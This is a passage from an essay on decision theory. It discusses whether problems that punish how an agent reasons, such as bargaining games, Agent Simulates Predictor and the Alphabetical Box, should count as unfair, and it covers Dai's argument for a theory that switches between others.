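Defenders of these theories say that the game is outside the fair class, because the same demand earns different amounts depending on what produced it. Critics find this too convenient. The second player follows the theory in dispute, and playing against another follower is an ordinary situation, unlike facing a demon invented to punish a theory. If her presence makes a problem unfair, the claim that the theory does best on fair problems leaves out many situations its followers would meet.

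The defenders' better reply is that nobody can profit by copying the rock. If a player sends a painted rock in her place because rocks do well, the second player can treat it as that player's demand and accept it only 55% of the time. This works only if the second player can tell a rock that somebody sent from one that was already there. Also, if two painted rocks are paired in a game where both sides make demands, the demands total $18 and both sides get nothing, whereas two reasoners could get $5 each.

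### Does it help to draw the class?

In an online exchange about Agent Simulates Predictor, Dai doubted that defining a class of fair problems was much use. He saw no sign that the puzzle was unsolvable, and suspected that a definition excluding it would mainly be an excuse for not solving it. He preferred to look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems that people, or AI systems, will actually face.

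The other participant expected that doing well on such puzzles would mean doing badly on others. Sometimes other players have a reason to get rid of anyone who is too clever, which is unfair but can't be helped. He also thought that defining classes had been productive, because one class had led to CDT and another to TDT.

Dai replied that an agent wouldn't have to accept the trade-off. If one theory does well on puzzles like this and another does well on everything else, the agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory. That procedure would itself be a decision theory, and it would do well on both kinds of problem.

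His argument works if the agent can sort problems without affecting its payoff. That is a safe assumption when payoffs depend only on choices, but it can fail when they depend on how the agent thinks. In the Alphabetical Box, a mind reader might punish an agent for weighing the consequences before deciding to follow the alphabet. A predictor that understands only simple agents may not understand one that switches between theories. And every theory in the provability framework has an evil problem, so any combined theory that fits the framework has one too.

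None of this helps an agent that has to bargain with somebody who responds to how it thinks. When causal theorists dismissed predictors as unfair, Yudkowsky asked, "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?" The same question applies to his own criterion, which excludes cases where people judge one another by how they reason, even though people do this in real life.
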